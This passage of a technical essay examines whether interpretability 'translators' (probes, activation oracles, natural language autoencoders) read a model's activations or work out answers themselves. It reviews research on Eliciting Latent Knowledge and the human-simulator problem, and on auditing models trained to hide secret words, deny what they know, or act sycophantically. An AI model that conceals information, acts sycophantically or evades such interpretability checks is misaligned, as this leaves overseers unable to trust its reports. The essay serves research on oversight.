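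Christiano also gave an illustration in which the translator always has 0.1% of the subject's complexity. If parameters stand in for complexity, a subject with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters needs a translator with 10<sup>9</sup>, and a subject with 10<sup>15</sup> needs one with 10<sup>12</sup>, which is as large as the first subject. The inequality allows much larger translators. If *g*(*H*) is 10<sup>10</sup> parameters and the whole subject does relevant work, the limits are 1.01 × 10<sup>12</sup> and just over 10<sup>15</sup>, about a thousand times the sizes in the illustration. So even if Christiano's hope is right, a translator could be a thousandth the size of its subject or just as large. The bound only makes it unlikely that the translator must be much larger than its subject.

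### Size, understanding and intelligence

A claim that a translator must be "comparable" to its subject could be about size or understanding. Two systems are comparable in size if they have about as many parameters or use about as much computation. They are comparable in understanding if each could draw the inferences that the other draws about the topic in question, and one is smarter if it could also draw inferences that the other can't. Systems of comparable size can differ greatly in understanding.

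The step from concepts to understanding is the least clear part of the argument. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares an advanced AI system to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a collection of electronics and has to explain how they work. That would be very hard, but suppose a villager hears a voice from one of the devices and only asks whether somebody is speaking to her at that moment. The answer is yes if the device is a telephone and no if it's playing a recording, even though the sound could be identical.

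To answer the villager's question reliably, the interpreter has to know the difference between transmitting a voice and storing one, but doesn't need to know electromagnetic theory, let alone how to design a telephone. If the physicist's notes contain the phrase "live call", the interpreter needs even less knowledge, just enough to recognise the phrase and know what it implies for the answer.

How much the translator must understand depends on the question and on how the subject represents the answer. In the transistor attack, if the subject has a variable for whether the footage still depends on what's in the room, the translator can read it without knowing anything about transistors. If the subject only represents the states of individual transistors, the translator has to trace how the corrupted memory changes the picture. That requires a good deal of the subject's understanding of that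 camera, but not its understanding of protein folding or Roman history. The argument therefore supports a need for comparable understanding only in some cases, and only of what the question is about.

Another argument from Christiano and colleagues comes closer to implying that translation requires a smarter system. They consider training AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor knows, through arguments, observations and experiments, so that people can label harder cases. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, and there's no particular reason why producing an explanation should take as little computation as producing a successful prediction. A future version of AlphaFold might predict the shapes of proteins better than today's, while a system that could explain why each protein folds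 as it does might take much more computation to train. In that case, assistants good enough to pass on everything the predictor knows would need more computation than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues count this as a failure, because they want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers skipping the explanations and searching directly for the changes to a person's model of the world that would most improve its predictions. But the best predictive model may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the footage and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

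However, both proposals are meant to give people the predictor's knowledge, whereas a translator for the SmartVault only has to answer a question about the diamond. The AlphaFold comparison shows that explaining everything might take a more capable system than predicting it, but it doesn't show that answering one question in familiar terms would.

Christiano and colleagues also give a reason why a correct translation may be easier to find than the knowledge it translates. In their thought experiment, our universe is a simulation, and the aliens who run it give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns it into pictures of people walking around. Discovering the rules of the simulation unaided might take humanity tens of thousands of years. Matching parts of the code to everyday objects might take only a few years, because the right match could "click into place"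 once somebody found it.

But Christiano and colleagues don't treat this as a solution. They want a procedure that would let people recognise the right match for any predictor, and they don't have one. A wrong match can also seem right, since a human simulator agrees with people in every case people can judge for themselves.

Even if finding the translation requires a great deal of understanding, the finished translator may not. A traveller who knows nothing of a language can use a phrasebook, although its author had to know the language well. Similarly, people could in principle examine a translator proposed by a very capable system without having to trust that system, but only if the translator is simple enough to examine.

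### Why a limit on size can exclude the honest translator

If small translators are easier to trust, it seems sensible to reward training for producing one. The usual method is to add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(T) + \lambda K(T)$$

*L*(*T*) measures how badly translator *T* does on the labelled questions, *K*(*T*) measures its complexity, and λ sets the weight on complexity. If the labels have no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator answer equally well and so have the same *L*. The one with the smaller *K* then has the lower total loss, however small λ is.

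The direct translator may get more complex as the subject model grows, while the human simulator doesn't. Suppose the human simulator takes 10<sup>10</sup> parameters and the direct translator takes 0.1% as many as the subject, as in Christiano's illustration. If the subject has 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the direct translator is ten times smaller than the simulator, so the complexity penalty favours it. If the subject has 10<sup>15</sup>, the direct translator is a hundred times larger, and the penalty favours the simulator. The two are the same size when the subject has 10<sup>13</sup> parameters. These numbers are invented, but any fixed ratio gives the same reversal at some size.

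A hard limit on size can rule out the honest translator entirely. If engineers allow at most 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, the simulator fits but the honest translator for the larger subject doesn't, so training could never find it, no matter how many labels people supplied. The simulator would pass every test on cases people understand, so the engineers could easily conclude that a small translator was enough. Tests on the smaller subject wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the penalty did select the honest translator there.

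The example deliberately assumes a worst case, in which translation gets harder as subject models grow. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every such situation at perhaps 50%. If stronger models keep a simple representation of everyday concepts, the direct translator could stay below 10<sup>10</sup> parameters indefinitely, and a complexity penalty would help.

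After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better methods. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. To avoid the growing penalty, some winners proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a translator for each. The penalty would apply only to the difference between one translator and the next. For the simplest predictor, the direct translator may well be the simplest option. After that, a small update to it might always incur a smaller penalty than switching to a human simulator.

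The numbers above show why this is appealing. Suppose the subject grows from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> parameters in a thousand equal steps. At 0.1% of the subject's size, the direct translator grows from 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, or about 10<sup>9</sup> per step. Switching to the human simulator would take 10<sup>10</sup> parameters, ten times as many, so training would not favor switching at any step, even though the final translator is a hundred times larger than the simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that this resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that starts out honest will stay honest, because the updates needed to keep it honest are small.

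The Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different way of predicting. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. A predictor can model the grid one cell at a time or in terms of gliders, which are small patterns that travel across it. There may be no halfway point between the two methods, but a predictor could still change smoothly from one to the other by averaging their predictions and slowly shifting the weight from cells to gliders.

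The translator can't change so smoothly, because a complete direct translator needs a new set of instructions for reading gliders as soon as they have any weight. If those instructions take 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, adding them incurs ten times the penalty of adding the human simulator, which favours the simulator for the new part. The predictor might have its own way of converting gliders into cells, which the translator could reuse. The Center replies that when translation is harder than either way of predicting, the predictor may improve more by using the capacity this conversion would need for the new method instead.

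According to the Center, the likely result is a mixture of the two kinds of translator. It would read the subject directly where the subject still used the old representation, and imitate a person where the subject had switched to the new one.

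## Telling a translator that reads from one that works out the answer itself

A larger size limit allows the honest translator, but it also allows translators that work out answers themselves. Suppose a subject model's activations hold the number 8051 and nothing else, and an investigator asks which prime factors the model has found. A translator that can factor reports 83 and 97. These are the correct factors, but the subject never represented either one. A translator that couldn't factor would have found only 8051, so in this case the ability to factor makes the translation less faithful.

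Unlike the human simulator in the SmartVault, this translator gives an answer that is true of the world but false about the subject, which matters whenever the question is about the subject. For example, a capable translator might recognise from a prompt's wording that the prompt is part of a safety test, and report that the subject sees it as a test even though the subject hasn't noticed.

### Random labels

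An early version of this problem arose with probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels parts of speech has found grammar in a model's activations or has just learned to do the labelling. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, to give each word one of 45 tags. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. ELMo can't represent tags that somebody invented afterwards, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

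$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on real tags (97.2%) but cut accuracy on random tags to 80.6%, so the larger probe had used most of its extra capacity to memorise.

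Other researchers soon objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, so the control is a trivial memorization task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model as the probe. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures roughly how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations.

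Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed the control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

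However, selectivity measures memorising, and the translator that factors 8051 doesn't memorise anything. Its arithmetic helps it find real primes but not predict random labels, so it would look highly selective. Any knowledge a translator has before it is trained on activations can raise its selectivity in the same way.

### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. Let *V* be the class of permitted readers, each of which takes an input *X* and assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Y*. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best reader in the class:

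$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces that uncertainty, where ∅ stands for no input:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose the subject's number is always the product of two different primes between 50 and 100. There are ten such primes and 45 pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, the uncertainty about the primes without seeing the number is log<sub>2</sub> 45, or about 5.5 bits. A reader that can factor the number gets all 5.5 bits from it, while one that can only check whether it is above 5,000 gets at most 1 bit. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary Shannon information, which is 5.5 bits here because the number determines the primes.

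Now suppose the subject factors the number and stores each prime in a simple form. The Shannon information about the primes is still 5.5 bits, because processing an input can't increase it. But if the weak reader can read the stored primes, its usable information can rise from 1 bit to 5.5. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no Shannon information but makes the message far more useful to anyone without the key.

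This is why weak readers are useful as evidence. If a reader that can't factor finds the primes, something else must have done the factoring, probably the subject. A reader that can factor could have worked out the primes itself, so its success shows only that the activations contain 8051. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes a similar point about linear decoders of brain activity. It calls information "explicit" if a linear decoder can find it, because a single neuron further along could read it too.

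A weak reader can miss things, though. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can carry a lot of information in a highly non-linear form that a restricted reader can't use. A linear probe might find nothing even if the primes are in the activations and affect the subject's behaviour.

### A map that can match any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if readers are unrestricted, checking that what they find affects the subject's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether they read the answer or worked it out themselves. The paper studies causal abstraction, in which researchers change a network's internal state and watch its output to test whether the network carries out a particular algorithm.

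One of their tasks uses sentences like "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ann". A simple algorithm for this task records whether the giver is the first or the second name, then outputs the other name. To look for that record in a network, researchers run it on this sentence and on another in which the first name is the giver. An alignment map φ converts the activations *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> from the two runs into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the record. The researchers copy those coordinates from the second run into the first, convert back, and let the network finish:

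$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big)$$

If the network uses the algorithm and φ has found the record, the output should change from "Ann" to "Bob". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

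1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation can produce any given output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, because the activations still determine the input, the map can compute what the algorithm would do and pick an activation that makes the network do it. The algorithm is then attributed to the network, although the map performs it.

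Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using small reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. These maps matched the models to the algorithm with near-perfect accuracy, even when the models had random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely.

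The theorem shows that a map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting, and in their tests a learned map failed on names that weren't in its training data. The learned maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test wouldn't have exposed the shortcut. The test data has to differ from the training data in a way that makes the shortcut fail.

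Researchers may miss little by restricting the map to linear functions. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable that researchers are looking for. More expressive maps increase this risk. In one case, such a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

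### Verbalizers and the text around an activation

A verbalizer is far more expressive than any of these maps, and it has a language model's knowledge of what is plausible. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same difficulty with decoders that reconstruct a picture from a viewer's brain activity. If the decoder can output only natural-looking images, the picture may look sharp and convincing, but some of its detail comes from the decoder's assumptions about images rather than from the brain.

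*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much verbalizers need the activations. It used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. A trained verbalizer that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on average. The same base model, given the text and the question but no activations, also scored 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 0.68 and the verbalizer scored 0.61.

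These results show that the benchmark can't distinguish reading from inferring, but they don't show which one the verbalizer does. To see whether inferring was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to plain Llama. This roughly matched the verbalizer on most kinds of question. It scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with the verbalizer's 0.79, and 0.76 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.84. The researchers also created cases in which the verbalizer had knowledge that the subject lacked. The verbalizer tended to answer from that knowledge, which is the 8051 problem in a real system.

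In 2026, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reported similar trouble with activation oracles, the verbalizers that Karvonen and colleagues had released. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up. Many apparent successes were what the paper calls text inversion. Much of an oracle's training is predicting the words near an activation, so it can recover and paraphrase those words without finding any other information in the activation.

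The researchers designed three tasks where this wouldn't help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three. In one, the subject had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning. The oracle had to predict the subject's answer, but it produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another, the subject received either a complete problem or one with essential information missing. The researchers chose phrases that appeared word for word in its reasoning on both, so the nearby text was the same and only the context differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. The subject may be responsible for some of these failures, since it might not yet have computed the answer or noticed that anything was missing.

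The third task was to detect sycophancy, where the subject had changed its answer to suit the user but never mentioned the user in its reasoning. In response, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributed the near-chance results on such tasks largely to poor calibration. The oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, but they put more probability on "Yes" when "Yes" is correct. On the paper's own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. The earlier tests, however, found an AUROC of only 0.60 for sycophancy, so calibration can't be the whole explanation. But that figure is weak evidence because it came from only ten sycophantic answers and ten ordinary ones.

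Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracle on questions that are hard to answer from the text so far but plausibly answerable from the activations. With this and other changes, its score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Even the original oracle could beat a text-only baseline with enough activations. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, more than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

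The improved oracle still often makes things up. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep only answers that appear at least eight times. On the Taboo secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Agreement filters out guesses, but it doesn't show whether the translator read the answer or worked it out, because a translator that can factor 8051 itself will answer 83 and 97 all ten times.

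### Descriptions that identify an activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have a test of their own built into the training. One model describes an activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and a good rebuild counts as success. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

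Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, and *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's autoencoders score about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score measures only whether a description picks out the right activation, not whether the description is true. In the toy case, "the product of 83 and 97" would get a perfect score because it is enough to rebuild an activation that holds 8051, even though the subject never represented either prime.

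Their example description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also gives the state's purpose, which is to soften bad news. The second model may need only the list of words to rebuild the activation. If so, the stated purpose could be false or missing without affecting the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested something close to this by deleting single claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the rebuild became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that truth does improve the score. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims raise the score by being close to the right topic, and that true claims do well because they're usually closest. Both trends were noisy, and all the claims were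 about the input text, not the model's reasoning. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training, though it should have fallen if false claims lowered the score.

The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its state at the line break mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each description, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word had a causal effect, but point out that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They add that an edit can change behaviour without showing whether the state is a belief, an instruction or a tendency toward some output. Although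 this distinction hardly matters for a rhyme, it matters a good deal if the claim is that a model believes it's being tested.

Other results suggest that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that performance on every auditing task improved early in training but could fall on some tasks with longer training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately.

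There is also good evidence that autoencoders can read information from activations, not only invent it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to conceal a secret word and subtracted the original models' activations from theirs. The autoencoder's descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models. The subtraction should remove much of what the input text contributes, and the autoencoder had no obvious way to learn the secret except by reading it from the activations.

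### Self-reports that bypass the state

Nobody knows for certain the right description for concepts like "deciding to soften bad news". *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training language models to report internal quantities that researchers can measure exactly, such as the activation of a single neuron. Its main neuron experiments used a model with about a billion parameters.

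After ordinary training on correct values, the reports correlated strongly with the real values on new text. Tang and colleagues then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in early layers, near the end of the text, the reports often followed the new value, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, away from the end of the text, the reports matched the new value no better than chance. The model was apparently estimating the neuron's value from other information instead of reading it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

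They largely fixed this by overwriting values during training as well, and rewarding the model for reporting whatever value was there. The reports then matched the overwritten values much more closely, and were about as accurate as before on values that hadn't been overwritten. They also did better on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training, so it may not transfer to concepts either.

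These models were reporting on themselves, unlike a separate translator, but the same training method could produce the same shortcut in both. A translator doesn't have to be large to work out an answer, since a model with a billion parameters could estimate the neuron's value from other clues.

### What each check can rule out

The simplest check is to run the translator without any activations. In tests of activation oracles on topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid, the oracle sometimes revealed more this way than with real activations, so its answers came from its own knowledge. A text-only baseline is stricter because it gives a comparable model all the text the subject model was given. Swapping in the activation from a different input tests whether the answer depends on the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with a fixed list of candidate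 answers and checks that their ranking changes. The strongest test is an intervention that changes one thing the subject model represents and leaves the rest alone.

Most of these checks can't distinguish the two translators in the 8051 example. Suppose the subject has factored 8051 and stores 83 and 97 separately from it. One translator reads the stored primes, while the other ignores them and factors 8051 itself.

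| Check | Translator that reads the primes | Translator that factors the number |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | Can't answer | Can't answer |
| Text-only model that can factor, given "8051" | The baseline also finds 83 and 97 | The baseline also finds 83 and 97 |
| Activation from 7387, which is 83 × 89 | Reports 83 and 89 | Reports 83 and 89 |
| Stored 97 overwritten with 89, number unchanged | Reports 83 and 89 | Still reports 83 and 97 |

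Only the last check separates them. A complete test would also check, from the subject's later output, that the subject uses the stored primes. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a Claude model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

But to overwrite the stored 97, somebody has to find it first, usually with a probe or another simple reader. That's feasible for a prime or a state capital, but much harder for a hidden goal or a concept that people don't have, which is where people most need a translator.

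A translator's failure to report a concept isn't conclusive either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles that failed to report particular concepts because of their fine-tuning. The oracles still represented these concepts internally, but later processing kept them out of the answers. In one oracle, undoing the fine-tuning in a group of middle layers raised the average probability of the missing word from 0.244 to about 0.44.

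So the risk of inference doesn't set a fixed limit on how large or general a translator can be. It limits what accuracy can prove. The extra information that a translator gets from an activation *h*, beyond the subject's input text *T*, is

$$H_V(Y \mid T) - H_V(Y \mid T, h)$$

If the permitted translators can already work out the answer from the text, the activation can't add anything, and even a perfect accuracy score wouldn't show that a translator was reading it. When accuracy is the only evidence, the translator has to be too weak to answer that particular question without the subject's activations, however capable it is at everything else. When researchers can intervene on the relevant state, they can test a much stronger translator. How strong it can be depends on how well they can find and change what the subject represents.

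## How much general knowledge a language-model translator uses

Every activation verbalizer contains a full language model, so it has far more general knowledge than any single translation could require. It's unclear whether a translator needs broad knowledge to work out what an activation means or only to put that meaning into words. If it needs the knowledge only for the wording, a narrow system could interpret the activations.

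### Training a language model to answer questions about activations

Most current verbalizers build on LatentQA, a task that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. To train a translator, they needed activations paired with questions and correct answers, but nobody can read the correct answer off an activation. They solved this by controlling the text that produced the activations. For example, if a hidden instruction tells a model to talk like a pirate, anyone who has the instruction can ask about the model's persona and supply the answer, without knowing how the model represents pirates.

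Training then repeats four steps:

1. The subject model processes a conversation that includes the hidden instruction, and the researchers save activations from one of its layers.
2. The decoder, which starts as a copy of the subject, receives some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
3. In an early layer, the saved activations replace the decoder's own activations at the placeholders.
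4. The decoder assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer, and training adjusts the decoder to raise those probabilities.

If *v* stands for the saved activations, *q* for the question and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>T</sub>* for the tokens of the correct answer, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary training objective for a language model, except that part of the input is activations instead of text.

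Activation oracles have the same objective. Karvonen and colleagues add the saved activation to the decoder's own instead of replacing it, because replacement made the activations at the placeholders grow as much as 100,000-fold during training. They made a more important change to the training data, which consisted of about 64,000 questions about hidden instructions, 336,000 yes/no questions about texts (such as whether a statement is true or a film review is positive), and 600,000 examples of predicting the words just before or after an activation, a task that needs no labels.

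Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one graphics processor. That is far too little training to teach a model English or much about the world, so nearly all of an oracle's general knowledge must come from the language model it started as.

### What oracles find in models that keep secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four auditing tasks, in which a model has learned something it doesn't reveal when asked. Their largest improvement over earlier methods that read a model's internals was on the Taboo game. In another, the model receives an encoded instruction and follows it without mentioning it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. In a third, the model assumes the user is a man or a woman but denies having this information, and the oracle identified the assumed gender 97% of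 the time.

For the last task, the researchers fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. An agent based on GPT-5 then used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning was about. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, which roughly means that it identified the topic but didn't notice that the advice was bad. An earlier method did equally well, but needed tuning for each task. A higher score may not have been possible, since only one of the six models misbehaved significantly on unrelated questions.

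Every oracle could read the model fine-tuned to keep a secret, despite having trained only on activations from the original model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could likewise reuse natural language autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models with little loss, except in the largest model they tried. Reuse probably works because light fine-tuning leaves most of a model's representations unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues warn that training a commercial model changes it in many more ways than their fine-tuning did.

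These results show that an oracle can report things that aren't in the text, but a secret word like "tree" is still an ordinary word. The PersonaQA dataset better tests whether general knowledge supplies the answers. The researchers invented 100 people and shuffled their attributes, so that someone called Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and prefer cricket. They fine-tuned models on the resulting biographies. The fine-tuned model read only "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the oracle had to name his country or favourite sport. General knowledge about names would lead it to the wrong answer.

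For open models, accuracy was about 5% with an untrained decoder and 14% with a fully trained oracle. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. So the oracles extracted some information that general knowledge couldn't supply, but not much. Accuracy may have been low partly because the subject models didn't represent the facts robustly. They correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts.

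### Narrow and varied training

Oracles trained only on questions about hidden instructions came close to the best earlier methods on the three secret-keeping tasks, but they were less reliable. On the gender task, one scored 91% with the best learning rate (the size of each training step) and 65% with the next best. Oracles trained on the full mixture varied much less.

More varied training data usually helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best on ten. Since the full mixture was also larger, they ran another comparison with 400,000 examples in each condition. An oracle trained on 60% nearby-word prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on labelled questions, despite seeing far fewer of those questions. Training on all million examples improved results further.

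A translator trained on a narrow set of tasks doesn't always generalise to new ones. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes a translator trained to classify and summarise texts, then tested on questions about specific facts. It scored 0.143 on BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to the reference answer, while a translator trained on all three tasks scored 0.361. Training the first translator on facts afterwards raised its score to 0.366 but lowered its score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195.

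Even a broadly trained verbalizer can lose to a specialist. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a translator to do one thing, which is to list all the instructions that a model was given. It receives activations from the last 128 tokens of the model's response and no question at all. After some supervised training, a second language model grades its lists, and reinforcement learning raises the reward

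$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{share of invented instructions} - \text{length penalty}$$

If the prompt has five instructions and the translator lists four of them plus one it made up, the reward is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72. The specialist averaged 0.754, while the best general verbalizer averaged 0.532. The specialist was expected to score higher because it had trained on exactly this reward, but the size of the gap suggests that general verbalizers miss many instructions or invent too many.

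In all of these experiments, only the last stage of training was narrow. The oracles trained only on hidden instructions started as general language models with billions of parameters, and so did PRISM's specialist. Their success therefore doesn't show that a narrow translator would be enough. It may instead show that a general language model already has so much general knowledge that almost any training on activations is enough to make it a translator.

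### A narrow reader with a general decoder

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the work between two parts. The encoder reads the activation but never receives the question. The decoder receives the question but never receives the activation, only the encoder's output. If *a* is an activation, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

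For Llama-3.1-8B, *W*<sub>enc</sub> has 32,768 rows, one per concept. Multiplying an activation by *W*<sub>enc</sub> and adding *b* gives each concept a score, much as 32,768 linear probes would. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and *W*<sub>emb</sub> turns the result back into a vector that the decoder can take as input. Each of the two matrices has about 134 million weights, which is a lot for a probe, but the encoder can't reason about the concepts it detects.

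Both parts first train together on web text, which Huang and colleagues cut into passages of three 16-token pieces. The subject model processes the first two pieces, the encoder reads its activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. If *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>16</sub> are the tokens of the third piece and *E*(*a*) is the encoder's output for the second, training minimises

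$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p(s_t \mid s_{<t}, E(a))$$

No one has to label anything. The encoder gets no information about what the decoder will have to predict, so it has to pick out concepts that are useful for many purposes.

The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the subject assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They keep only conversations in which the subject's answers to several questions agree with one assumption. These labels are more about the subject and less about the text than most labels that activation oracles train on.

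After training on 78 user attributes, the system answered questions about two new ones, age and gender. With enough training on web text, it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the whole activation. So for this task, a linear reader that passes on only 16 concepts per token loses little of the information needed, though the 16-concept limit did hurt performance on some more complex tasks. The choice of concepts also mattered, since performance was poor when Huang and colleagues used concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool for splitting activations into parts.

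One of their examples suggests that the decoder used general knowledge as well as choosing words. A hidden instruction implied that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The decoder had to choose between "male", "female" and two other options. The encoder passed on several concepts, including two labeled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". Inferring "male" from these requires knowing that Jeff and Luis are usually men's names. However, an automated system wrote the labels and may have described the concepts too narrowly. If the concepts actually represent something closer to "male", the decoder didn't need to infer it from the names.

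### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

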